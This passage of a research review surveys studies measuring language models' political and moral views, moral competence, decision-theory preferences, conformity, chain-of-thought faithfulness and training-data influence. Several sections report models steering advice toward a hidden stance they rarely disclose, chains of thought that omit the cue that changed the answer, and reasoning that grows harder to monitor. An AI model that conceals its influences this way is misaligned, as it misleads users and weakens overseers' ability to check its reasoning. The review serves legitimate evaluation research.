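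This is surprising, because Santurkar and colleagues had found that human feedback moved language models towards liberal, educated and wealthy Americans. The formula may partly explain it. If two options have rewards of 1 and 0.8, their probabilities are 55% and 45%. If the rewards are 10 and 8, the probabilities are 88% and 12%, although the ranking is the same. A reward model that uses small numbers therefore produces more even probabilities, and will seem closest to groups whose members are evenly split. Counting how often the highest-scoring option is a group's majority answer would avoid this problem.

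### A model's own side in the advice it gives

*Advising or Convincing?* (Pradhan, Fore and colleagues, 2026) examines how far models' own positions affect their advice. The researchers asked six models 220 contested questions about public policy, moral dilemmas, etiquette, software and trust in AI. They first made each model choose a side. Then, in new conversations, they asked it either to argue for a given side or to help a user who was leaning towards one side think the question through. Two other models scored the replies from −4 to 4, and the researchers set the sign so that a positive score meant the reply favoured the side the tested model had chosen.

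Let a be the score when the user leans towards the model's side and b the score when the user leans the other way. Pradhan and colleagues measure the model's own influence as (a + b)/2 and the user's as (a − b)/2. A model that always follows the user has a = 4 and b = −4, so its own influence is 0 and the user's is 4. The table shows the average a and b for the policy questions, calculated from the published influences.

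| Model | User leans the model's way (a) | User leans the other way (b) | Replies with no verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.6 | 2.9 | 0.1 | 3% |
| Ministral 14B | 3.3 | −2.7 | 25% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 3.1 | −2.6 | 13% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 2.9 | −2.6 | 5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 1.0 | −0.4 | 89% |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 0.7 | −0.6 | 88% |

Ministral, Qwen and GPT mostly followed the user, Grok often argued for its own side, and Sonnet and Muse seldom reached a verdict. Yet when asked to, all six could argue for either side at nearly full strength. Pradhan and colleagues conclude that training caused the differences in advice. That seems right, but training includes pretraining, so one would need to test the base models to find out how much of the difference comes from each company's post-training.

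A model can have a position without stating it. When forced to choose on the policy questions, Muse took a strong position on 73% of them and Sonnet on 4%. Across all five subjects, 85% of replies that argued against the user's view didn't mention that the model had a view of its own.

Ministral's policy advice followed the user almost perfectly, but the researchers could still detect its own side inside the network. They trained a linear probe, a simple classifier applied to a network's internal activity, to detect whether the user's side matched the model's. The probe identified Ministral's own side with 0.88 accuracy, against a baseline of 0.53. Pushing the internal activity in the opposite direction reversed the advice of two of the three models they could test this way. For Qwen, the average score fell from 1.29 to −1.76. A random push of the same strength had little effect.

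These experiments show that a model can represent a side that its answers don't reveal, and that this hidden side can influence its advice. They don't show how the model arrived at that side, because a model that picked it by repeating popular opinion could represent it just as clearly.

### Translation, forced choices and wording

A difference between languages may come from a bad translation. To check this, Levy Yeyati and colleagues replaced the official Spanish and French versions of the Political Compass with new machine translations. Of the 13 shifts that were robust to the choice of statements, 12 kept their direction and remained robust. Smaller differences were less reliable. Qwen's economic score had been 0.3 points further left in Spanish than in French, but with the new translations it was 1.1 points further right.

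Forced choices can create opinions that a model wouldn't otherwise express. On the question about sex between unmarried adults, the model that Durmus and colleagues tested chose "depends on the situation" 67.3% of the time by default. Without that option, it would have had to take a position. But forced choices don't always distort results. Huang and colleagues found that verdicts from a choice between two statements had a median correlation of 0.92 with verdicts from free sentences. A researcher can include a neutral option, report how often the model chooses it or refuses to answer, and compare some forced answers with free ones.

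Negative questions are a particular problem because the meaning of "yes" after "Wasn't what Finn did wrong?" can depend on the language. Huang and colleagues found that the opening "yes" or "no" conflicted with the meaning of the whole sentence in 3.3% of replies to plain questions and 31.3% of replies to negative ones. Researchers who count only the first word could mistake a difference in grammar for a difference in moral views.

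Repeating a question reduces random variation in the answers, but doesn't remove the influence of a particular wording. Suppose that the share of "yes" answers varies between wordings with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, and that individual answers to the same wording vary with a standard deviation of 40 points. With w wordings and n answers to each, the standard error is

√(0.2²/w + 0.4²/(wn))

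Asking a question ten times in each of ten wordings gives a standard error of about 7 points, compared with about 20 for asking it a hundred times in one wording.

Weeber and colleagues used both methods, sampling 30 answers to each prompt and using several wordings. They then dropped the nine least stable models, so their finding that answers differ little between languages may not apply to models whose answers are easily swayed. Results also depend on the choice of questions. GPT-3.5 moved by 4.8 points between English and French on the Political Compass, but in the study by Weeber and colleagues its answers differed significantly between languages on at most two of eight policy issues. A researcher should therefore check whether a difference also appears with a second set of questions before attributing it to culture.

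## Testing moral and philosophical judgement without an answer key

A researcher usually can't check a model's answer to a moral question against an answer key, and agreement with public opinion may only show that the model repeats it. But she can test how the answer depends on the facts of the case.

### The facsimile problem

In February 2026, Julia Haas and colleagues, from Google DeepMind and several universities, published *A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models* in *Nature*. One obstacle they describe is the facsimile problem. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) explains this as the difficulty of telling whether a model is reasoning about a moral problem or reproducing patterns from its training data.

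The roadmap by Haas and colleagues distinguishes moral performance from moral competence, according to UAB Reporter (2026), a news site of the university where co-author Joshua May teaches philosophy. Performance means giving morally appropriate answers, and competence means giving them because of morally relevant considerations. Tests designed for people can't separate the two in a model trained on both the questions and the commentary on them. Haas and colleagues therefore want new, adversarial questions that a model will fail if it guesses the expected answer.

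*Moral evaluations*, a set of class slides by Moore and Gottlieb that discusses the facsimile problem, gives a pair of cases about a couple who want a child but can't conceive because the husband is infertile. In one case, the husband's father insists on having intercourse with the wife and asks her to hide it from her husband. In the other, the father donates sperm through a licensed clinic, and everyone knows and consents. Either way, the child will be the husband's half-sibling, so both cases resemble the stories of incest that most text condemns. A model that repeats this condemnation will treat the cases alike. One that considers deception and consent may still express doubts about the donation, but it should judge the first case much more harshly.

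Passing a few adversarial questions doesn't show that a model is competent, because it may have learned a pattern that happens to fit them. Haas and colleagues also want testers to be able to change details in each question, some morally relevant and some not. For example, lying to one's spouse is usually wrong but may be fine if it protects a surprise party. Moving the lie from Monday to Tuesday should not affect the judgement. If a model judges many combinations of such details correctly, that is evidence of competence.

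### What a test can measure

Suppose a manager asks a model whether to dismiss a worker who missed three shifts. Among details about the new rota and the office move, her long message mentions that the worker had asked for leave to care for a sick child and nobody replied. A researcher can check whether the model identifies the unanswered request, gives it more weight than the office move, and asks what the contract says about emergency leave. Deleting the request from the message should make the model's judgement less favourable to the worker, while changing the worker's name should make no difference. If the model excuses this worker because nobody replied, it should also excuse a less sympathetic colleague in the same position. Researchers can run all these checks without agreeing on whether the dismissal would be right.

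Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar's *Beyond Verdicts* surveys 69 papers from 2020 to 2025 that tested the moral competence of language models.

| What the papers tested or used | Number out of 69 |
|---|---|
| Verdicts on cases | 68 |
| Comparison with a reference answer | 52 |
| Justifications for verdicts | 33 |
| Consistency across similar cases or repeated questions | 28 |
| Weighing of morally relevant features | 23 |
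| Whether a verdict was reasonable, even if it differed from the reference | 10 |
| Recognising that more information is needed | 3 |

The reference answer often comes from paid online workers, so a model can score well by predicting what most of them think. Snoswell and colleagues argue that reasonable people disagree on most complex moral questions, and that no way of combining their judgements produces a correct answer. They would rather test whether a model stays within the range of reasonable verdicts, along with three things that don't depend on the content of the verdict: whether it gives adequate reasons, treats similar cases alike and makes understandable mistakes.

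They also object that almost every paper used short, tidy cases in which nearly every detail mattered. In the dismissal example, such a case would reduce the manager's message to "A worker missed three shifts because of a sick child after her request for leave went unanswered," with the relevant facts already picked out for the model.

### Five dimensions of moral competence

Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025), in *Discerning What Matters*, tested five abilities: identifying the morally relevant features of a case, weighing them, explaining why they matter, reaching an overall judgement, and recognising what further information would help. Members of the public and six models answered questions about 12 published dilemmas, covering all five abilities. Another 590 people then compared the answers in pairs.

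From these comparisons the researchers estimated a score β for each model, with the human answers fixed at zero. The probability that a judge prefers the model's answer to the human one is

1 / (1 + e^(−β))

No model did significantly worse than people on any of the five abilities. GPT-4o did best at identifying relevant features, with a β of 0.33, which means judges preferred its answer about 58% of the time.

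For a second experiment, Kilov and colleagues wrote 12 new cases that included irrelevant details and left out morally loaded words. Three of the six models now did significantly worse than the public at identifying relevant features. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score fell from 0.14 to −0.35, which means it won 41% of comparisons with people, down from 53%. No model differed significantly from people at giving reasons or reaching a judgement.

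The model did worse on the new dilemmas than on the published ones, as it would if it were repeating memorised commentary. But the new cases also had added details and plainer language, and either change could have caused the drop. Testing each new case with and without the added details would separate these explanations.

The comparison with people also favours the people, because the researchers chose the best of several human answers to each case but took each model's first answer. And the judges didn't rate professional philosophers significantly above the public. Perhaps the philosophers reasoned no better about these cases, but if the judges couldn't recognise better moral reasoning, we can't learn much about the models' reasoning from the judges' ratings either.

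### Listing considerations

Later results were more favourable to the models. Lazar, in *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?*, describes a follow-up with 1,000 generated cases, in which models listed the morally relevant features before and after the researchers added distractions. The two lists largely agreed. *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (2026) sets out this method, which doesn't require researchers to decide whether a list is correct. But a model that listed "harm, fairness and honesty" for every case would also produce matching lists. Adding a relevant fact and checking that it appears in the list would catch such a model. Lazar acknowledges that the test may not discriminate well enough, although a very small model did badly on it.

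A similar doubt applies to *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (Zhu and Lazar, 2026), which reanalysed *MoReBench* (2025). For *MoReBench*, philosophers wrote detailed criteria for a good analysis of each dilemma. When models analysed the dilemmas freely, even the best met only about 70% of these criteria. Zhu and Lazar instead asked the models to write their own criteria, and measured how much of the philosophers' content these covered.

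| Model | Free analysis | Writing criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 70.9% | 89.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 68.2% | 88.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 71.9% | 83.6% |
| Mistral 7B v0.1 | 54.1% | 85.7% |
| LLaMA 3.2 3B | 54.4% | 81.2% |

Zhu and Lazar conclude that models are much better at moral reasoning than earlier work suggested. Yet Mistral 7B, a small model from 2023, covered more of the philosophers' criteria than Gemini 2.5 Pro. The most likely explanation is that the task mainly tests knowledge of standard moral considerations, which appear often in training text. Zhu and Lazar distinguish this knowledge from the ability to organise considerations into a well-argued answer. Free analysis comes closer to testing that ability, and there the small models scored at least 10 points lower than the large ones.

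### The same dilemma in different words

Soyoung Oh and Vera Demberg showed in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* (2025) that small changes in wording can alter a model's verdict on a moral dilemma. Renaming the two options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" was enough to change models' choices. They concluded that earlier findings about models' moral preferences don't hold up.

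Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans (2026), in *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*, tested nine models as agents that had to choose whether to act or hold back. In one scenario, chemicals are leaking from a plant and an engineer wants the agent to intervene, but the agent's instructions are to wait for approval. In another, the agent can recommend an expensive upgrade to a confused elderly customer. In the third, a customer asks a financial company's agent about privacy, and the agent can answer directly or link to the company's policy. The researchers wrote each scenario in five wordings and at five levels of stakes, ran each combination 100 times per model, and measured four properties.

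| Property | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Verdict stability | Rewording doesn't change how often the model acts |
| Monotonicity | As the stakes rise, the rate of acting moves in one direction or stays the same |
| Decisiveness | The model doesn't choose almost at random |
| Pareto viability | If everyone affected prefers an option and the rules permit it, the model chooses it |

Apart from a correction for sampling noise, monotonicity is the overall change in how often the model acts, divided by the sum of the sizes of the changes from each step to the next. If a model recommends the upgrade 90%, 70%, 80%, 40% and 10% of the time as the price rises, the overall change is 80 points and the individual changes add up to 20 + 10 + 40 + 30 = 100 points, so its monotonicity is 0.8.

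Most models did well on monotonicity but not on stability. Rewording a scenario without changing the stakes changed Claude Sonnet 4.6's rate of acting by up to 99 percentage points, and eight of the nine models shifted by more than 50 points in at least one scenario. Doing well in one scenario didn't predict doing well in another. For example, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.99 out of 1 overall on the chemical leak but 0.21 on the privacy question.

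These measures can reward opposite policies. On the privacy question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 nearly always answered directly and Kimi K2.6 usually gave the link, yet both scored about 0.8. A model that never acted would get full marks on the first three properties but zero on the fourth, because acting is right in half of the clear-cut cases and 50% accuracy counts as zero. Its overall score would also be zero, because that score is a geometric mean. But a model can still score high by following a fixed rule until someone in authority tells it otherwise, which takes very little moral reasoning.

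Large shifts between wordings are evidence that something other than the premises influenced the verdict. They don't show that a model never reasons, because wording also affects people. In a 1981 experiment, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease expected to kill 600. When the options described lives saved, 72% chose the programme with a certain outcome, but only 22% chose it when the same options described deaths. Libert and colleagues had no human participants, so we can't tell whether people's verdicts would have shifted less in the same scenarios.

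### Consistency across thousands of choices

*Incoherent Values?* (2026) tests monotonicity, which means that a model should choose an outcome at least as often when the feature that makes it desirable gets stronger. For example, if a model chooses saving ten people over some fixed alternative in half of the trials, it should choose saving twenty over that alternative at least as often. The researchers took 100 statements and wrote seven versions of each, with the desirable feature getting steadily stronger. Models then chose between each version and 30 unrelated statements, 20 times per pair. Few people have written about most of these comparisons, so a model can't easily repeat a popular answer.

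Lazar reports that when models compared two versions of the same statement, they picked the better one about 97% of the time. But even for the best models, only 70% to 80% of the seven-step sequences were in the right order throughout, against 10% for a base model. Part of the shortfall may be sampling noise. If a model's true rates of choosing two neighbouring versions are 50% and 60%, then with 20 trials each, the better version will be chosen less often than the worse one about 21% of the time. A researcher could simulate a perfectly consistent model with the same choice probabilities to see how many sequences would still be out of order.

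### Newcomb's problem

Some contested questions have parts that people can agree on. For instance, people who disagree about whether to maximise welfare can still agree on what someone who wants to maximise it should choose in a given case. RIET Lab's *Can language models reconstruct a moral argument?* similarly distinguishes matching people's moral preferences from applying a moral theory to a situation.

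Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969, allows the same separation in decision theory. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) gives the usual version. A transparent box contains $1,000, and an opaque box contains either $1 million or nothing. You may take both boxes or only the opaque one. A very accurate predictor has already put the million in the opaque box if it predicted that you would take only that box, and left it empty otherwise.

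Evidential decision theory recommends the action that would be the best news about the outcome. If the predictor is right with probability p, the expected winnings are

one box: 1,000,000 × p

both boxes: 1,000,000 × (1 − p) + 1,000

In Newcomb's problem, if the predictor is right 99% of the time, taking only the opaque box yields $990,000 on average and taking both yields $11,000, so evidential decision theory recommends taking one. Causal decision theory considers only what your choice can cause. The money is already in place, and taking both boxes gets you $1,000 more whatever the opaque box contains, so this theory recommends taking both. In the 2020 PhilPapers survey, 39% of philosophers favoured taking both boxes and 31% favoured taking one.

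DTBench, a set of 537 questions written mostly by the decision theorist Caspar Oesterheld, covers this and similar problems. Epoch AI explains that 407 of the questions test skill and have right answers, while the other 130 ask about attitudes, such as whether to take one box. A skill question might ask what evidential decision theory recommends if the predictor is right only half the time. The answer is to take both boxes, because taking one is then worth $500,000 on average and taking both is worth $501,000.

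Oesterheld and colleagues reported in 2024 that more skilled models tended to favour evidential decision theory. This correlation doesn't show that better reasoning leads to that view, because more skilled models are usually also newer and trained differently, and models from the same company aren't independent cases. More skilled models may also have learned more from online discussions in which one-boxing is popular, which would make skill and preference rise together even if neither caused the other. *Every major LLM is a 1 box smoking thirder*, an informal comparison that found the models unanimous, suggests this explanation and mentions LessWrong, a forum where many people write about decision theory.

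An experiment in *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL* shows that training can change the preference without presenting any argument for the new view. The researchers trained Kimi K2.6 on a prisoner's dilemma against copies of itself. Two copies that cooperate get 1 point each, and two that defect get 0. If only one defects, it gets 2 points and the other loses 1. The training compared each answer with a group of other answers from the same model. If a share c of the group cooperates, the average scores are

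cooperate: c − (1 − c) = 2c − 1

defect: 2c

Defecting therefore always scores 1 point more than cooperating, so training reinforces defection, even though a group does better if everyone cooperates than if everyone defects. After training, Kimi was 3.4 times as likely to call causal decision theory correct. On the attitude questions, 24 answers moved from the evidential recommendation to the causal one, and 2 moved the other way. Kimi may have reached these new answers by reasoning, but if so, the rewards determined which line of reasoning it preferred.

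The wording of a question also affected Kimi's view. The trained model answered "yes" in 18 of 20 trials when asked whether cooperating with a copy of oneself is irrational, but never when asked whether LessWrong recommends irrational behaviour in the same dilemma. Kimi's written reasoning suggests that the forum's name led it to agree with what most people there think. The name could count as evidence if Kimi had reason to trust the forum, but the information about the dilemma was the same both times.

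A researcher can test whether a model applies a theory or repeats a famous answer by asking it about less famous problems with the same structure. A pilot test by jacktlab, in *Every Major LLM Endorses Newcomb One-Boxing*, suggests that models cooperate with a copy less often than they take one box in Newcomb's problem, though the reasons for the two choices are much the same. A larger study, the thesis *Lielo valodas modeļu lēmumu teorētiskā uzvedība Ņūkomba tipa problēmās*, varied the themes and payoffs of such problems to create 64 versions and collected 5,760 answers from 15 models.

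Changing the predictor's accuracy is an even simpler test. If the predictor only tosses a coin, both theories recommend taking both boxes, and a model that still takes one is repeating the usual answer. Another test is to make both boxes transparent. If you can see the million, evidential decision theory also recommends taking both boxes, so a model that defends one-boxing on evidential grounds should change its answer. Functional decision theory, a rival popular on LessWrong, still recommends taking one, because it treats your choice as also determining the prediction.

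Researchers can also score how well a model judges arguments with disputed conclusions. Epoch AI describes a dataset in which experts rated the quality of 1,461 arguments against positions in philosophy, decision theory and AI safety. A model's score is the correlation between its ratings and the experts'. A model could do well partly by recognising objections that philosophers often praise. The most informative items would therefore be bad arguments for popular conclusions and good arguments for unpopular ones, as in tests of belief bias.

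### Would a model have condemned slavery?

Moral opinion also changes over time. Societies that once accepted slavery now prohibit it, as the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Moral Development* notes. Nearly all modern text condemns slavery, so a modern model that condemns it may just be repeating that text. A vintage model trained on the text of a slave-holding society, such as British and American writing up to 1800, looks like a better test. If it concluded that slavery was wrong, it would be disagreeing with what most people in that society accepted.

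But that text already contained the case against slavery. Quakers in Germantown, Pennsylvania, protested against it in 1688, and Olaudah Equiano published an account of his own enslavement in 1789. A model that condemned slavery might be repeating this minority view, and the wording of the question could make that likely. Suppose only 10% of passages about slavery condemn it, because most are about trade or property, but 70% of passages that discuss whether it is *wrong* condemn it. A model that simply continued the text would then usually say yes when asked whether slavery is wrong.

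Removing abolitionist writing wouldn't solve the problem, because defenders of slavery described their opponents' arguments to answer them. Choosing a much earlier society wouldn't solve it either. Aristotle defended slavery in the *Politics*, but he also reported that some people thought it contrary to nature, and far too little ancient text survives to train a capable model.

A model that defended slavery could still be reasoning. If it accepted Aristotle's premise that some people are slaves by nature, it could validly draw a terrible conclusion. The verdict alone is therefore weak evidence, and it is better to test how the model reaches it. A researcher could describe an invented country where people born in summer own people born in winter, because everyone believes that the winter-born can't govern themselves. She could then add that winter-born people who escaped have governed their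 own towns well for a century. If the model had defended the practice because of this supposed incapacity, it should now withdraw that defence. It should do the same when given equivalent evidence about people enslaved by the society whose writing it was trained on. If it withdraws the defence only for the invented country, its verdict on the real one probably comes from its training text.

ProgressGym, which Tianyi Qiu and colleagues released in 2024, provides some material for historical tests. It contains text from the 13th to the 21st century and 18 models, two for each century. Its tasks include following changes in human values over time and predicting later values from earlier ones. But the historical models are modern Llama 3 models trained further on old text, so they may still contain information about how later generations came to regard slavery. Even a model that lacked this information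 could predict a change in values by continuing a trend, without identifying any reason for the change.

### Is consistency enough?

Lazar thinks the most important test still ahead is coherence, meaning whether a model's judgements about different cases make sense together. Language models can easily justify either side of a question. If a model has to stick to the same reasons in other cases, its justifications become better evidence of what drives its verdicts, and its behaviour in new situations becomes easier to predict. Snoswell and colleagues make the related point that, in a society whose members disagree about morals, we expect other people to be reasonable rather than to share our views.

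However, a consistent model may be repeating a consistent tradition. A model that had memorised the rulings of a strict religious code could treat like cases alike without working out any ruling itself. Lazar's own results raise this possibility, because models were more consistent about statements close to their post-training than about other statements. Libert and colleagues also warn that training models to score well on their measures could produce rigid rule-following.

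People get their moral views from their culture too, so it would be unfair to demand that a model invent its morals from nothing. Someone who reasons from principles she learned as a child is still reasoning. A student in Moore and Gottlieb's class asked whether we could prove that humans are morally competent by the standard that researchers apply to language models. Lazar points out that people are often incoherent, and that institutions and other people help to restrain them.

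The most useful cases expose a conflict within a moral tradition. Many people say that every life matters equally, yet give more to save one named child than to save several unnamed ones. A model that echoes them should reproduce both the principle and the exception. A researcher could disguise the conflict as, for example, a choice between repairing one named sailor's lifeboat and repairing a boat that carries eight strangers. After the model answers, the researcher would point out the conflict. The model might give up the exception or defend it with a reason, such as a special duty to people one knows. Either way, it should apply that decision to the next ten cases, including those in which most people would do the opposite.

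## Checking what produced the answer

Consistent answers show that a model follows some pattern, but not why it does. To find out what produced a particular answer, a researcher can change a possible cause and see whether the answer changes. She can rewrite the question, add an opinion to the prompt, change the model's written reasoning, or alter the activity inside the network. She can also estimate how much particular training documents influenced the answer.

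### Planting an opinion in the prompt

Researchers can add an opinion to a prompt and remove it again, which they can't do with the popular opinions a model learned from its training text. In *Are DeepSeek R1 and Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, Chua and Evans (2025) put a cue in front of multiple-choice questions from MMLU, such as the statement that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is B. They kept the questions on which the model chose B only with the cue. A second model then judged whether each chain of thought stated that the cue had changed the answer, and not just what the professor thought.

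One question is which culture, once known as the temple-mound builders, lived mainly on maize and squash. The correct answer is the Mississippian culture, but the professor favours the Hohokam. In one chain of thought, the model identifies Mississippian as the best fit, then switches to Hohokam, citing the professor's opinion. In another, it states only that the Hohokam built temple mounds, so a reader would think the model had made an ordinary mistake about archaeology.

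The table shows how often the reasoning mentioned the influence of three cues. One cue is a black square that appears next to the correct option in several worked examples and then next to one option in the real question.

| Model | Professor's opinion | Black square | Long argument for one option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 68% | 35% | 47% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 59% | 25% | 34% |
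| QwQ-32B (Qwen) | 47% | 17% | 16% |
| Best model without reasoning training | 13% | 3% | 2% |

When the cue was a user who objected and asked "Are you sure?", all the models admitted the influence almost never.

Some chains of thought that don't mention the cue may be accurate. About 10% to 30% of answers changed with the cues, but random variation and small differences in wording changed 1% to 5% without them. If 10% of answers change with a cue and half of those changes are noise, accurate chains of thought would mention the cue for only half of the changed answers. Running each question several times with and without the cue would show which changes are reliable.

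Chua and Evans suspect that training explains the gap between the two kinds of model. DeepSeek-R1's training mainly rewarded correct final answers, whatever the reasoning looked like. Training for older models usually scored the whole response, and a response may score badly if it mentions that the model copied a professor. When the researchers had GPT-4o score pairs of responses, it gave higher scores to the ones that didn't mention the influence. This evidence is indirect because GPT-4o was a stand-in for the reward models that companies use.

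An expert's opinion is evidence, so a model that follows the professor may be reasoning rather than echoing. To check, a researcher could say in one version that the professor studies the mound builders, and in another that the professor chose a letter by rolling a die. A model that switches to the professor's answer equally often in both versions is responding to the title.

### Following a stated majority

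The same method works with "most people say B". In the 1950s the psychologist Solomon Asch asked people to match the lengths of lines after several actors had all given the same wrong answer, and many people repeated that answer. *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models* (Rajasekaran and Vasileiou, 2026) adapted the experiment to six models, including GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon.

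They first had each model fill the gap in a sentence 100 times. In "the ______ destruction of the rainforest proceeded as scheduled", GPT-6 Luna most often wrote "relentless". They then had each model choose from two candidate words and two fillers, with and without a report that other participants had all picked the candidate the model chose less often. The table shows how much more often the models chose that word when told that ten participants had picked it, in cases where the other candidate was the model's favourite.

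| Word the participants picked | Average shift |
|---|---|
| Another word the model often wrote itself | 49 points |
| A word it never wrote, close in meaning to its favourite | 30 points |
| A word it never wrote, partly similar in meaning | 24 points |
| A word it never wrote, far in meaning | 0 points |

Rajasekaran and Vasileiou conclude that conformity depends on how close the suggested answer is to the model's own. But a consensus could produce much the same pattern if it had the same effect on the odds of any suggested answer. Suppose it always multiplies the odds of the suggested word by 10. A word that the model picks 30% of the time would go from odds of 3:7 to 30:7, or 81%. A word that it picks once in 10,000 trials would rise to about once in 1,000, and a test with 100 trials would probably show no change. Under Bayes' rule, equally reliable reports should get the same weight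 whatever they favour, so these results don't show that the models conformed irrationally. Several words also fit each sentence, so switching between them often isn't a mistake.

Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026), in *LLMs Trust Their Own*, tested twelve open-weight models on questions with one correct answer, ranging from line-length comparisons to logic problems. Each model saw seven other participants give the same wrong answer. On average, the models adopted that answer 13.3% of the time when they answered directly and 6.7% when they reasoned in writing first. But written reasoning also made the models better at the tasks, and models conform less on tasks they can solve, so the drop in conformity doesn't necessarily mean they became more independent.

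In the most telling part of the experiment, the researchers told each model that it belonged to Group Blue and that the others belonged to Group Blue or Group Green. Without written reasoning, the models adopted the wrong answer 16.4% of the time when the majority was blue and 4.2% when it was green. The colours carry no information about who is right, so an answer that depends on them isn't a reasoned one. With written reasoning, the gap narrowed to 8.0% against 4.8%. People showed a wider gap in a 1990 experiment cited in the paper, adopting an obviously wrong answer 58% of the time when it came from their own group and 8% when it came from another group.

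A dissenting participant who gave the correct answer did less to reduce conformity in the models than in people. In Asch's experiments, one such ally cut conformity from about 32% to 5.5%. In the models, an ally from the same group as the majority made hardly any difference, averaged over three ways of dividing the participants into groups. When the majority belonged to the model's own group and the ally to the other, conformity rose from 16.7% to 21.4%.

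A model that disagrees with the majority in its prompt may still be repeating the majority opinion in its training text. For example, it may reject seven participants' claim that whales walk only because the opposite opinion is more common in that text. Tests should therefore use questions where the popular answer and the valid one differ, and the participants should sometimes support one and sometimes the other.

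### Corrupting the written steps

If an answer depends on the written steps, an error in those steps should change it. Suppose a model is working out the last day to give notice on a lease that ends on 31 December, and writes that the tenant must give two months' notice. A researcher changes "two" to "three" in the model's reasoning and lets it finish. If the answer becomes 30 September, the model used that step. If it stays at 31 October, the model got the number elsewhere, perhaps by going back to the question.

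Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?*, turned this idea into a score for each step. They slightly changed the numbers in a step, stopped the reasoning there, and measured the probability that the model gave its original final answer. They did this once with the earlier steps intact and once with the numbers in those steps changed too. The score is

½ (|a − b| + |c − d|)

where a and b are the probabilities with the step intact and altered when the earlier steps are intact, and c and d are the same probabilities when the earlier steps are altered. For example, altering a step might lower the probability from 96% to 94% in the first case and from 55% to 15% in the second. The score is then ½ (0.02 + 0.40) = 0.21. The model hardly needed the step as long as the earlier ones were sound, but it could use the step to recover when they weren't.

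Zhao and colleagues call a step decorative if it scores 0.005 or less. On competition mathematics problems, nearly 60% of the steps of Qwen3.6-35B were decorative, about 35% of Kimi-K2.6's and nearly 30% of Nemotron3-Super-120B's. Some of them were steps in which the model appeared to check its own work. When the researchers deleted the lower-scoring half of Nemotron's steps, it still got most of its accuracy back from the rest, while deleting high-scoring steps quickly ruined it. They also trained a smaller model on shortened reasoning, which cut its average length from 732 to 488 tokens and left its accuracy at 88%. (That is a reduction of a third. The paper gives it as 66%, which is the share that remained.)

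The score can underrate early steps because the model has to answer right after the step being tested. Early in a long calculation, the model may have almost no chance of giving the final answer, with or without the error, so the step scores close to zero even if everything later builds on it. This may be one reason why later steps scored higher on average. The deletion test doesn't make the model answer early, but it can also underrate the deleted steps, since the remaining steps can contain results that the model obtained using them. A better check would be to alter an early step, let the model write all the later steps again, and see whether the error reaches the answer.

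Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (July 2026) describes two experiments on models' reasoning traces. In 2025, Subbarao Kambhampati's group at Arizona State University replaced a model's correct traces with wrong or irrelevant ones, and its performance on a formal reasoning task didn't suffer. In 2024, researchers at New York University showed that strings of dots could replace a readable chain of thought. William Merrill, one of the researchers, told the magazine, "There's no guarantee the chain of thought has to be meaningful in any sense."

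Kambhampati's explanation is that models do "approximate retrieval", which is between pattern matching and reasoning but closer to pattern matching. On this view, the written steps work like words that people mumble to jog their memory. They make the model more likely to produce a suitable piece of text, whether or not they make sense. This could explain why meaningless text sometimes helps. It less easily explains why a precise change in a step sometimes produces the matching change in the answer, since jogging the model's memory would not be expected to turn 31 October into 30 September. Zhao and colleagues found such steps, though fewer than one might expect.

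### Reasoning that stays unwritten

If a step is decorative, the model didn't need that piece of text, but the network may still have done the same reasoning internally. The dots, for example, contain no argument, yet each one gives the network another round of computation.

Unwritten reasoning is also becoming more common. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has also reported that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. This complicates tests such as the Zero-CoT Probe, which forces a model to answer immediately to expose memorised answers. A model may now reach a correct immediate answer by reasoning.

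Weaker models may need to write out the steps to reach an answer. Llama 3 8B, fine-tuned on invented facts, answered every question about a single fact correctly. It could usually combine two facts when it wrote out the steps, but never without them. The same written step can therefore be necessary for one model's answer and make no difference to another's, so a researcher has to run the corruption test on the model and the kind of question she is studying.

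### Tracing an answer to training documents

If a model is repeating an answer, the answer should depend heavily on training documents that state it. The most direct way to check is to remove those documents, train the model again and ask the same question. Vintage models, which are trained only on text from before a certain date, are a crude version of this experiment. Retraining a large model to test each document would cost far too much, so researchers use influence functions to estimate how removing a document would change the answer.

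An influence function asks how the probability of an answer would change if training gave a document slightly more weight. For a question q, an answer a and a document z, the estimate is

influence = ∇log P(a | q)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇log P(z)

The last factor lists how the probability of the document changes as each weight changes, which gives the direction in which training on the document moves the weights. The first factor does the same for the answer. H describes how strongly the rest of the training data constrains each weight, so multiplying by its inverse shrinks the changes to weights that would hardly move.

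Suppose a network has two weights, and after this correction the document raises the first by 3 units and lowers the second by 1. If each unit of the first weight raises the answer's log-probability by 2 and each unit of the second raises it by 4, the influence is 3 × 2 − 1 × 4 = 2, which is positive, so the document made the answer more likely. Real models have billions of weights, too many for anyone to compute H exactly, so in 2023 Roger Grosse and colleagues at Anthropic used an approximation that worked for models with up to 52 billion weights. In small models, the most influential passages tended to share words with the prompt, while in larger ones they more often shared its ideas.

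Laura Ruis and colleagues applied the method to recall and reasoning in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024). For two models, with 7 and 35 billion weights, they estimated the influence of 5 million pre-training documents on answers to 40 factual and 40 mathematical questions. The mathematical questions involved short arithmetic, the slope of a line through two points, and simple equations.

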